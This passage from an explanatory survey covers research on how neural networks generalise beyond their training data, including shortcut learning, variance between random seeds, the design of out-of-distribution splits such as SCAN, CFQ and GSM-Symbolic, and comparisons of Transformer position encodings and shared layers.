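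Suppose 950 of 1,000 pictures have the usual background and 50 do not. Separating all 1,000 by shape takes large weights. If the background does most of the work for the 950, the shape weights mainly have to handle the 50 exceptions, and much smaller weights will do. The mixed rule is therefore the max-margin solution. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. With $r$ as the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the pictures, they prove that

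$$1-2\sqrt r\;\le\;v\;\le\;\frac1r-1.$$

When $r$ is below $1/16$, $v$ is above $1/2$. Switching the background then moves $h(x)$ by more than 1, which is enough to change the classification of any picture that the classifier had got right by the minimum margin. As exceptions become more common, $r$ approaches 1 and the upper limit on $v$ falls to zero. The classifier gets all 1,000 training pictures right, including the exceptions, so its accuracy on familiar data can be close to perfect even when it depends heavily on the background.

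A second mechanism, called a statistical skew, arises because training stops before gradient descent reaches its final solution. In the version with only four kinds of picture, that solution ignores the background, but reaching it takes a very long time. If a share $p$ of the pictures has the usual background, the first step changes the background weight $2p-1$ times as much as the shape weight, or 0.9 times as much when $p$ is 0.95. Later steps undo this, but they shrink as the classifier becomes more confident, and the background's relative influence falls only as $1/\ln t$ after training time $t$. Halving that influence requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

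To test this mechanism in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images and added a shortcut that indicated the right class in one copy and the wrong class in the other. They then duplicated the helpful copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Duplication changes the proportions without adding new points, so it creates a statistical skew but not a geometric one. Networks trained on the skewed set depended more on the shortcut, both for digits and for photographs of ten kinds of object.

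Shortcuts are also hard to list in advance. In another experiment, most of the cat and dog pictures had a blue tint and a minority had a green one. The tint was unrelated to the animal, yet accuracy fell by about 20 percent or more when all the test pictures were green. Nagarajan and colleagues traced the drop to a correlation between the animal and the difference between two colour channels, a pattern nobody would notice by looking at the pictures.

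The proofs cover linear classifiers on deliberately easy tasks, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect deep networks to fail in further ways. Their theory also does little to explain why identical training runs would differ, because a dataset has only one max-margin classifier, whatever the starting weights. A deep network can reach many different solutions, and which one it reaches depends more on chance.

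### One architecture, many seeds

A random seed is a number the computer uses to generate the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Repeating a run with a different seed changes nothing that a researcher would normally report.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a specific task. All 100 runs began from the same copy of BERT and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples.

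They then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. In MNLI, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it. In HANS it often doesn't. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The table gives accuracy on MNLI and on three of the HANS constructions in which the shared words mislead. Random guessing would score 50 percent on HANS.

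| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Sentences with prepositional phrases | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The runs behaved similarly on MNLI. Any two gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the items on average, and all 100 mislabeled the same 526 of the 9,815 items. On swapped subjects and objects, some runs always took the shortcut and others often avoided it. Every run failed on passives, so the shortcut was a shared bias there and the seed hardly mattered. The widest ranges come from a few of HANS's 30 constructions, and results on five of its six broader categories were fairly consistent across runs. Changing the seed therefore changed a few specific behaviors that MNLI had left undetermined, rather than everything the model had learned.

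McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit MNLI equally well and that small accidents determine which one the network reaches. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the runs which did well on word-overlap items and those which did badly lie in separate basins, which are regions of low-error weight settings separated by settings with higher error.

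D'Amour and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on images. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with 50 random seeds on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also did 30 fine-tuning runs of BiT, a larger network pretrained on some 300 million images. They tested both models on corrupted copies of the ImageNet test photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

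| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

BiT was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on both ordinary and corrupted images, but its runs still differed far more on the corrupted ones. The spread between runs was smaller than ResNet-50's on pixelated images and larger on images with altered contrast. ImageNet scores did not reliably predict which runs of either network would be most accurate on corrupted images.

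D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT-large from scratch five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on MNLI. Across the 100 resulting models, the rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was 0.07, so picking the model with the best MNLI score would have been about as good as picking at random for HANS. MNLI accuracy was more strongly correlated with accuracy on misspelled sentences, at about 0.4. On StereoSet, which tests how far a model's completions follow social stereotypes, the five copies' scores spanned 3.35 points. This was a wider range than that of the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those models differed in size, architecture and training data.

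This makes comparisons based on single runs risky. McCoy and colleagues found a standard deviation of 17 points across runs for swapped subjects and objects, so the difference between two single runs of the same model has a standard deviation of 24 points. A 20-point gap between two architectures trained once each would therefore be almost no evidence that one architecture is better. Ten runs of each would reduce the standard error of the difference to about 8 points.

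In-distribution scores can vary between seeds too, especially when the training set is small. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports variances across five seeds that correspond to standard deviations of 3.6 points on COPA, a small test of cause and effect, and 0.3 points on a large set of question pairs. Some of this variation comes from which items happen to be in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tunes two BERT models 1,000 times each on a small paraphrase task. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, which would fall to an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited test set. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its good and bad runs differed in their actual in-distribution performance. Those runs do not illustrate underspecification, because a large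 enough in-distribution test would separate them.

### Two clusters of runs

When seeds matter this much, a scaling curve with one run per model size can mislead. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes, runs either handled the longer numbers well or mostly failed, with few scores in between.

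Size mainly changed how likely a run was to land in the successful cluster. To see how this affects a curve, suppose a successful run scores 90 percent and a failed run scores zero.

| Relative size | Runs that succeed | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 8 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The mean rises smoothly and describes no actual model, since no run scores anywhere near 54 percent. The most common score jumps from 0 to 90, as if the ability had appeared at a particular size. A researcher with one run per size might see a jump at any point, and has a 6 percent chance of a success at size 4 followed by a failure at size 8. Zhao and colleagues found real curves of these different shapes by following single seeds across sizes. (A seed shared by two sizes does not give them related starting weights, so each such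 curve is a series of independent draws.)

The average score of the successful runs also rose with size. No run succeeded until the network had three layers in one series of models, or a certain width in the other. Above that size, some runs abruptly began to succeed, though most still failed. On a second task, counting upwards from one number to another, one-layer models were nearly perfect at the training lengths, but all of them failed at twice the maximum training length, however wide they were. In deeper counting models, the mean score fell and then rose as width increased. The dip came entirely from a lower chance of success, as the successful runs kept improving throughout.

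The clusters could be an artefact of scoring, because a long sum counts as wrong if even one digit is wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted symbol in each answer, and the clusters remained.

Grammar provides a clear case of underspecification. To turn "the bird will chase the dog that can bark" into a question, a model can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, and both rules give "will the bird chase the dog that can bark?" For "the bird that can sing will fly", only the main-clause rule gives the correct question, "will the bird that can sing fly?" Every question in the training data and the in-distribution test fitted both rules, so a model that had learned either one would score about 100 percent on that test. On the out-of-distribution test, a model using the main-clause rule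 would score 100 percent, and one using the first-auxiliary rule would score zero.

With three layers, most runs scored around 70 percent on that test, indicating that they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100 percent and some scored zero. The extra layers made it easier to learn a rule but did not determine which one, so the larger models differed more from one another. In the rest of the training text, more sentences with a clause embedded in the middle made the correct rule more likely, but some runs learned the wrong one even when all of the added sentences were of this kind.

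### Larger pretrained models

The BERT and ResNet results are old. BERT-large had 340 million parameters. Current language models are far larger and learn from much more varied text, so BERT's scores on HANS don't predict theirs. But researchers have continued to measure the effect of the random seed, and the general pattern has partly held up.

Average results vary little between runs of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the held-out loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.008 between runs. Averaging the predictions of several runs still improved the loss, so the runs must make partly different mistakes. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs across five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters,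 and found that training was highly consistent overall, with a few outlying runs. These results suggest less instability than the BERT experiments do, though a broad average can easily hide a difference on one construction.

Scores on narrower tests vary more between training runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that three pretraining runs of one model differed by 0.5 points on an average over many tasks and by 1.6 points on BLiMP, a test of grammar. The method being studied appeared to harm grammar slightly with one seed and help it with another. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread well, and any average over many tasks will vary less than a single test. Still, a researcher who used only one seed could have reported either harm or benefit. For fine-tuning, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the variation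 between otherwise identical runs was roughly twice the sampling error usually quoted.

Repeating the full training of a large model dozens of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took two Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights of the last layers with random ones, and trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10 percent of the mixture, the smaller model's 80 runs split into two clusters, one near zero and one at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The larger model's runs all reached about 25 percent or more, but they split the same way when the mixture contained fewer MMLU questions. The loss on the training text showed no clusters.

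This extends the finding to models already trained on a very large body of text, and the larger model needed less data to succeed reliably. The experiment is a limited stand-in for independent pretraining, because all the runs started with most of their weights from the same model. The clusters also mostly reflect whether a run had relearned to answer in multiple-choice form, which is much simpler than answering correctly.

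## How out-of-distribution splits are built

Researchers can make an in-distribution split by shuffling the data and dividing it. To make an out-of-distribution split, they have to choose something to withhold from training and keep the training and test sets as similar as possible in every other way. Otherwise, a drop in the score could have several causes. Most disputes about these splits concern what else differs between the two sets, and whether any learner could have worked out the right answers from the remaining training examples.

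### Longer inputs and larger numbers

A length split withholds from training every example longer than a cutoff and keeps the same words and rules on both sides. It exposes models that have learned something tied to the training lengths, such as stopping after 22 actions. Lake and Baroni checked for that fault on SCAN's length split by ignoring the network's signal to stop until its answer had the correct length. Accuracy rose from 20.8 to 60.2 percent for the network that scored highest on this split, so about half of its errors came from stopping too early. The network with the best overall record improved only from 13.8 to 23.6 percent, so most of its errors had another cause.

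For arithmetic, length means the number of digits. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021) describes models trained on numbers of up to 50 digits and tested on 60-digit numbers. Models of every size succeeded when the training data went up to 60 digits, but with the 50-digit cutoff, the smaller models failed more often than the largest. Generating the training numbers from a different random seed changed accuracy beyond the cutoff by 20 to 40 percentage points, so a comparison based on one training sample could easily rank the models incorrectly.

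A researcher can also withhold a range of values from training. *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019) reports on small networks that were trained on integers from 0 to 150 and then tested on integers above 150. They did poorly at addition but came closer to their usual accuracy at picking the largest number in a list.

The best-known collection of such tests is the Mathematics dataset, introduced in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019). A program generates school-level questions as plain text, with two million training questions for each type. The interpolation tests use the same ranges as training. Any particular test question has at most a one in 100 million chance of being generated, so at most 2 percent of the test questions should already appear among the two million. The extrapolation tests go beyond the training data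 in one respect at a time, such as larger numbers, more numbers or more nested steps.

Success in one of these respects did not guarantee success in another. Networks that could add and subtract larger numbers than any in training failed completely when they had to add more numbers at once than in training. The average extrapolation score does not show this difference. Comparing that average with the average interpolation score is also a little unfair, because the interpolation tests cover every type of question and the extrapolation tests cover only some.

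A test item can be unfamiliar even when it falls inside the training range. Saxton and colleagues trained their networks on sums of up to ten random integers, then tested them on 1 + 1 + ... + 1. The networks were right for up to six ones but answered 6 for seven ones. Seven terms is well within the training range, but a random generator almost never produces seven ones in a row, so an ordinary held-out test would hardly ever catch the error.

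### A word seen only alone

Another SCAN split withholds the longer commands that use one verb. The training data contain "jump" only as a one-word command, along with every command built from the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run opposite left". The test set contains all the longer commands with "jump". Lake and Baroni repeated the one-word command until it made up about a tenth of the training examples, so the networks were trained on the word many times. The best network got 1.2 percent of the test commands right.

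The same procedure with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3 percent. The networks seem to have done better because the left-turn action also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so they had seen it in many contexts, whereas the jump action occurred only in the answer to "jump". The two splits were built the same way but therefore withheld very different amounts of information.

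The "jump" split may not be solvable from the training data alone, because nothing in that data proves that "jump" combines with "twice" in the way "walk" does. People assume that it does because they know both words are verbs. Lake and Baroni accept that a network might lack evidence that the two words work alike, so they added a few longer "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining commands rose to 38.3 percent with eight added commands, 77.8 percent with 16 and 88.4 percent with 32. Eight examples would be more than enough for a person, so missing evidence explains only part of the failure.

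According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Lake and Baroni criticised their own first splits and, with Loula, proposed new ones that only rearrange familiar words. *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021) describes one in which "around" and "right" both occur in training but never together, and the test set contains every command that combines them. This is a fairer test because the model has seen each word used with other words, such as "around" with "left". The networks still failed to learn the general rule.

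*Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) reversed the SCAN task, so that the model receives the actions and has to produce the command. Models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed version.

### Choosing combinations by compound divergence

In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) replaced hand-picked cases like "jump" with a measure that applies to any split. They developed the measure for Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), a set of 239,357 English questions about films, people and companies that the model has to translate into database queries. A program builds each question and its query from 443 rules and records which rules it used.

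The atoms are the individual rules, and the compounds are combinations of them, or more exactly the connected pieces of the diagram that shows how the rules fit together in a question. If the training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then "Who produced Inception?" has familiar atoms in a new compound. A good split should have nearly the same atoms in nearly the same proportions in training and test, but compounds that differ as much as possible.

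To measure the difference, Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient. If item $k$ has frequency $p_k$ in the training set and $q_k$ in the test set,

$$C_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\,q_k^{1-\alpha}.$$

The coefficient is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. The divergence is 1 minus the coefficient, with a different $\alpha$ for atoms and compounds:

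$$D_A=1-C_{0.5}(\text{atoms}),\qquad D_C=1-C_{0.1}(\text{compounds}).$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, training and test frequencies count equally, which suits the aim of matching them. With $\alpha=0.1$, the sum depends mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. For example, a compound that makes up 25 percent of the test set and 1 percent of the training set adds 0.18 to the sum when $\alpha=0.1$ but only 0.05 when $\alpha=0.5$. With either value, it would add 0.25 if it were equally common in both sets and nothing if it never occurred in training.

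Large compounds contain smaller ones, so counting them all equally would count some differences several times. Keysers and colleagues therefore give a compound little weight when it nearly always occurs inside the same larger one. If 90 percent of its occurrences are inside one larger compound, its weight is at most 0.1 in any question where it appears only inside that compound. They also keep only the compounds with the highest total weights, because there are too many to track them all.

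To illustrate the two divergences, suppose each picture shows one shape in one colour, and the task is to name both. The split withholds the four combinations on the diagonal of the shape-by-colour grid.

| | Circle | Square | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | test | train | train | train |
| Blue | train | test | train | train |
| Green | train | train | test | train |
| Yellow | train | train | train | test |

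There are eight atoms, four colours and four shapes. Each accounts for one eighth of the atoms in the training set (3 of 24) and one eighth in the test set (1 of 8). The atom divergence is therefore

$$D_A=1-8\sqrt{\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac18}=0.$$

No combination occurs in both sets, so every term in the sum for compounds is zero and $D_C=1$. This is the ideal split.

Withholding all four red shapes would also give $D_C=1$. But red would then make up half of the test atoms and none of the training atoms, so only the shapes would contribute to the atom sum, giving $D_A=0.5$. A model could fail this test just because it had never learned what red looks like.

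Suppose instead that the test contains the diagonal plus four combinations that also occur in training: red square, blue triangle, green star and yellow circle. All eight are equally common. The atoms still match, and the compound divergence is

$$D_C=1-4\left(\tfrac1{12}\right)^{0.1}\left(\tfrac18\right)^{0.9}\approx0.52,$$

which is close to the half of the test set that is new.

Neither divergence measures whether the test is solvable. If the task is to name the colour and the shape, a learner that treats them separately can name a red circle without having seen one. If the task is instead to predict an arbitrary price assigned to each combination, no learner can work out the other four prices from the 12 in training. Both tasks have $D_A=0$ and $D_C=1$.

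CFQ has too many questions to split by hand, so Keysers and colleagues use a greedy algorithm. It starts with empty training and test sets and repeatedly adds the question that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. Occasionally it removes a question to escape a dead end. For the hardest splits, the targets are an atom divergence of at most 0.02 and the highest achievable compound divergence. The table compares these maximum-divergence splits with other ways of dividing CFQ. The last column gives the average length of the training queries divided by that of the test queries.

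| Split | Atom divergence | Compound divergence | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.01 |
| Longer queries withheld | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0.49 |
| Whole query patterns withheld | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.98 |
| Maximum divergence (three splits) | 0.020 | 0.69 to 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.84 |

Even withholding whole query patterns leaves the compound divergence close to zero, because the smaller pieces of each withheld pattern still occur in training.

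All three architectures that Keysers and colleagues tested scored above 97 percent on random splits and averaged below 20 percent on the maximum-divergence splits. Between those extremes, compound divergence predicted accuracy well, with an $R^2$ of 0.81 to 0.88, compared with 0.11 to 0.22 for the length ratios. But splits with almost the same divergence can differ a lot in difficulty. On the first of the three maximum-divergence splits, the architectures scored 29 to 37 percent, well above their averages, so a result on one such split needs checking on others.

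The researchers tuned the training settings on a random split. Tuning on examples that diverge from the training data as the test set does would have leaked information about the test, and the score would have measured how well an architecture can be adjusted to one known shift.

Researchers can vary compound divergence by degree, so they can also use it to test whether more data helps after the error on a random split levels off. In *-CFQ*, Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020) trained a Transformer of fixed size for a fixed number of steps on up to nearly 900,000 questions. On random splits, the error began to level off between 100,000 and 300,000 questions. At high divergence, it was still falling at the largest training sizes but remained far higher. Even at a divergence of 0.2, the error was about ten times as high as on the random split.

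### Held-out attribute combinations

Image datasets can be split similarly, by withholding certain combinations of size, shape and colour from training while still including every individual value. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier studies defined a new combination differently. In some, a test image could share only one relevant attribute with the nearest training image, while in others it could share all but one, so the scores were not comparable.

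The orthotopic framework (an orthotope is a box in any number of dimensions) makes this choice explicit by adding a similarity index $c$, the smallest number of attributes that a test image may share with its closest training image. For example, adding four sizes to the four colours and four shapes makes 64 kinds of picture, and a split could reserve one value of each attribute, say red, star and large.

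| $c$ | Withheld from training | Kinds withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | nothing | 0 |
| 2 | large red stars | 1 |
| 1 | anything with at least two reserved values | 10 |
| 0 | anything with at least one reserved value | 37 |

At $c=3$ the test is in-distribution. At $c=0$ training contains no red objects, stars or large objects, so the test requires extrapolation to new values. The two middle rows both test new combinations but expose different failures. When $c=2$, a network that has stored "red star" as a single unit can still recognise a large red star, because training includes red stars of other sizes. When $c=1$, training includes no red stars, so the network has to recognise the colour and the shape separately.

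In this small example, the training set also shrinks as $c$ falls, from 63 kinds of picture to 54 and then 27, which would make the test harder for a second reason. Camposampiero and colleagues report that they kept the number of training images and the number of combinations fixed in their experiments.

They trained more than 5,000 models on six sets of images. No model generalised properly at $c=0$, while nearly all were perfect in distribution. Between these extremes, accuracy usually rose with $c$. On two of the sets, most models scored close to 100 percent at the intermediate values and struggled only at $c=1$. Withholding only a single corner of the attribute space would have made these models appear to handle new combinations perfectly.

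The orthotopic split also needs only one training run, whereas withholding one pair of attributes at a time needs a separate run for each pair, or 15 runs for six attributes. However, it requires attribute labels for every image, which are easy to produce for computer-generated shapes and much harder for ordinary photographs.

### New combinations that do the same thing

A test item can be a new combination without requiring a new answer. In SCAN, "walk and jump" and "jump after walk" have the same answer, so a model could have practised the answer to a command it had never seen. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) calls two sequences of operations equivalent if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, and shows that shared equivalences can account for most of a model's apparent success.

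The models receive a string of letters and the names of several functions to apply in order. In one design, the functions are six random lookup tables that each replace every letter with another. Different sequences of these tables practically never have the same overall effect. The models trained on 80 percent of the possible sequences and were tested on the rest. Models that saw only final outputs in training got 0 percent right, even with sequences of just two tables. Adding a function that does nothing made accuracy nearly perfect. "A, nothing, B" has the same effect as "A, B, nothing", so the test sequences were now written differently from the training sequences but had the same effects.

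The second design uses ordinary operations such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels or finding the most frequent letter. Many different sequences of these operations produce the same result, at least on some inputs. As Pruthi and colleagues increased the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in the training data from none to all, accuracy rose from near zero to 70–80 percent.

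That result depends on a loose definition of equivalence, in which two sequences count as equivalent if their outputs match on as little as 1 percent of inputs. With no shared equivalences, accuracy was 28 percent at a threshold of 50 percent and 84 percent at a threshold of 95 percent. Pruthi and colleagues attribute the higher figures to weaker equivalences that the stricter definitions missed. This is plausible, but a test set that shares almost no outputs with training may also be harder in other ways. The second design alone therefore can't show how much of the effect comes from equivalence, and the lookup tables are better evidence.

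A score of 0 percent invites the objection that the test was impossible. It wasn't. Suppose that training includes the sequences "C then A", "C then D" and "B then D", and the test asks for "B then A". Because every lookup table is reversible, a learner can apply "B then D", run "C then D" backwards, and apply "C then A". In symbols, with the rightmost function acting first,

$$A\circ B=(A\circ C)\circ(D\circ C)^{-1}\circ(D\circ B).$$

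The three training sequences therefore determine the answer, provided that each name always refers to the same table, but the models failed to find it. Other models, also trained on the intermediate outputs, were nearly perfect on the same split.

Those models lost accuracy when functions tended to appear in different positions in training and test, for example mostly first in training and mostly last in test. Matching how often each atom appears is therefore not enough if its position also matters.

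Equivalence matters for larger models too. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to predict the output of programs from a coding benchmark that includes several programs for the same function. Training on some versions substantially improved accuracy on the others, even when the researchers replaced the function names with random strings. Accuracy improved only a little on functions with no version in the fine-tuning data. The researchers could not control the structure of these programs and do not claim that equivalence was the only cause.

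### Renumbered questions and pretrained models

When a language model is trained on much of the web, its training data includes "jump twice" in ordinary English, so leaving the phrase out of a later round of training doesn't make it new to the model. Replacing "jump" with an invented word would avoid the overlap, but the model would still use what it had learned about how English verbs behave.

This kind of exposure does not always help. Tsarkov and colleagues cite follow-up work in which pretraining on text did not remove the drop in CFQ accuracy as compound divergence rose. This may be because English text contains few examples of how to turn a question into a database query. Camposampiero and colleagues found that image networks pretrained on ImageNet generally did worse on new attribute combinations than networks trained from scratch. A low score from a pretrained model is therefore still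 informative, though a high score may mean either that the model generalised or that it was trained on something very similar.

Models may have already seen the questions in a public benchmark. One response is to write new questions in the same style, as GSM1k does for the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) instead turns 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generates 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The exact wording and answers change, but the solution steps stay the same, so a model that had memorised the original questions should do worse on the new versions.

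Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, and 21 of them scored higher on the original questions than the centre of their score distribution on the new sets. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B and larger for several others, including Gemma2-9B. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. The researchers took these results as a sign that some models had trained on the test questions and, more broadly, that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

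They also stressed how much scores varied between the 50 sets of 100 questions. The gap between the best and worst set was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But if a model gets 80 percent of questions right and its answers are independent, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the gap between the best and worst of 50 sets would be about 18 points. The variation shows that the models were unreliable on questions with the same solution steps, but not that they were more erratic than their average scores would imply.

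*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models, all openly available and with fewer than 30 billion parameters, to check whether the drops were statistically significant. The analysis accounts for the 50 versions of a question not being independent, since they share its difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

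Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. After correcting for number size, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. One model, phi-2, did worse on the new versions when it answered in words, but not when it wrote a program and left the arithmetic to a computer, so its problem was probably calculation. For two others, Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns.

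This criticism weakens the original conclusion but doesn't reverse it. With only 100 original questions, a score of 80 percent on them has a standard error of 4 points, so a test would often miss a real drop of a few points. The non-significant results for 12 models therefore don't show that those models had no drop. But the agreement among 21 of 25 models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 100 questions. If the original questions were slightly easier than their variants, as the smaller numbers in the originals suggest, nearly every model would have scored higher on them whether or not it had memorised anything.

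Accuracy dropped much more when Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant remark to each question. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, with the largest drop, 65 percent, for Phi-3-mini. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question without the remark mostly didn't help. The statistical reanalysis did not cover this part of the study, and differences in number size could hardly produce a drop that large. All the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

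### What a split needs in order to separate models

A split can only separate models if it is solvable. If no learner could pass, differences between scores reflect which model's guesses happen to suit the test. The most convincing proof that a split is solvable is a solution that uses only the training data, such as the algebra for the lookup tables or a model that passes after training on the same sequences. A person's success is weaker proof, because people may use knowledge that isn't in the training data.

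A split also reveals little about which model is better if all the scores are near the bottom or top of the scale. When Keysers and colleagues applied their maximum-divergence method to SCAN, two kinds of Transformer scored 1.1 and 1.2 percent, with margins of error of at least half a point. One may well be better than the other, but this test can't show it. At divergences up to about 0.2, all the architectures scored close to 100 percent on SCAN, so those splits didn't separate them either. A series of splits with increasing divergence is safer than one extreme split, because at least some are likely to produce scores between these extremes.

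Clean labels are especially important on a hard test, because people tend to attribute failures to the model and may overlook labeling errors. Programs that generate questions can also generate the correct answers, but they can produce nonsense, such as a problem whose answer is a fraction of a person. For GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues added conditions to rule this out, read ten samples from each template, and reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

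Finally, researchers need to know how the training and test data differ. Even in CFQ's maximum-divergence splits, training queries are shorter on average than test queries, so some of the failures may be due to length. Testing each kind of novelty separately reduces this problem. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) does this for two architectures that answer questions about short stories, one based on quantum circuits and the other on ordinary neural networks. They scored within 5 percent of each other on longer stories and on substituted words, but differed by at least 10 percent on new combinations of familiar parts.

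## Architectures that tie on one split and separate on another

Two architectures with the same in-distribution score can differ greatly on out-of-distribution inputs. Csordás and colleagues showed this in 2021 by comparing four versions of the Transformer on five sets of tasks. Their networks had between 0.3 and 48 million parameters and learned each task from scratch, whereas current language models are far larger and are first trained on a huge body of text. Using small networks let the researchers change one part of the architecture at a time and repeat most runs with five random seeds, which few people can afford to do with a large model.

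### Position encoding and shared layers

A Transformer turns each word of its input into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every vector with information from the others. Attention on its own takes no account of word order, so the network also needs a position encoding. An absolute encoding adds a vector $P_i$ for the $i$-th place in the sequence to the vector $E_{w_i}$ of the word that stands there:

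$$H_i=E_{w_i}+P_i.$$

If no training example is longer than 26 symbols, the network never uses $P_{27}$ during training, so its response to that vector is undetermined. A relative encoding makes the attention between positions $i$ and $j$ depend on the distance between them, through $P_{i-j}$, and leaves the word's vector unchanged. Neighbouring words are one step apart however long the sequence is, so what the network has learned about neighbours still applies in longer sequences, where only the longest distances are new.

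The second change, sharing weights between layers, should help with new combinations of operations. Suppose a task applies a series of operations to a list. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer has its own weights, and successive layers tend to learn successive operations. If "reverse" always comes before "copy" in training, the first layer may learn only to reverse and the second only to copy, and the network then can't do them in the other order. A Universal Transformer uses the same weights in every layer, so an operation learned for one step is available at every other step. But with the same number of layers, it has fewer weights to store what it learns.

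### Four versions on four tasks

The table gives the mean accuracy of each version on four out-of-distribution tests, with in-distribution accuracy in the last column. The SCAN test uses commands with more than 26 actions. The PCFG test uses list-editing instructions longer than those in training. In COGS, the model must produce the logical form of an English sentence, and the test sentences have new combinations and deeper nesting. The place-value questions, from the Mathematics dataset, ask for a particular digit of a number.

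| Test | Standard | Shared layers | Relative positions | Both | In distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 30% | 21% | 72% | 100% | 100% for all |
| PCFG | 65% | 78% | – | 85% | 92 to 97% (standard version) |
| COGS | 80% | 78% | 81% | 77% | 100% for all |
| Place value | 12% | 20% | – | 75% | 80% standard, 100% others |

The two gaps are there because training with relative positions and unshared layers was unstable on those tasks. In some runs the accuracy suddenly dropped to zero and never recovered.

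In-distribution scores were generally perfect, with two exceptions. On PCFG, the standard version scored between 92 and 97 percent, depending on a training setting. On the place-value questions, it averaged 80 percent over five runs, with a standard deviation of 45 points. Four perfect runs and one run at zero would give those figures, so the typical run was probably perfect there too.

Size can't explain the differences. The version with both shared layers and relative positions was smaller than the standard one, with 366,000 parameters to 992,000 on SCAN and 8.4 million to 44.7 million on PCFG. But neither change helped on every dataset. Sharing layers without relative positions helped on PCFG but hurt slightly on SCAN. On COGS, the version with both changes scored lowest, although all four versions were within four points of each other.

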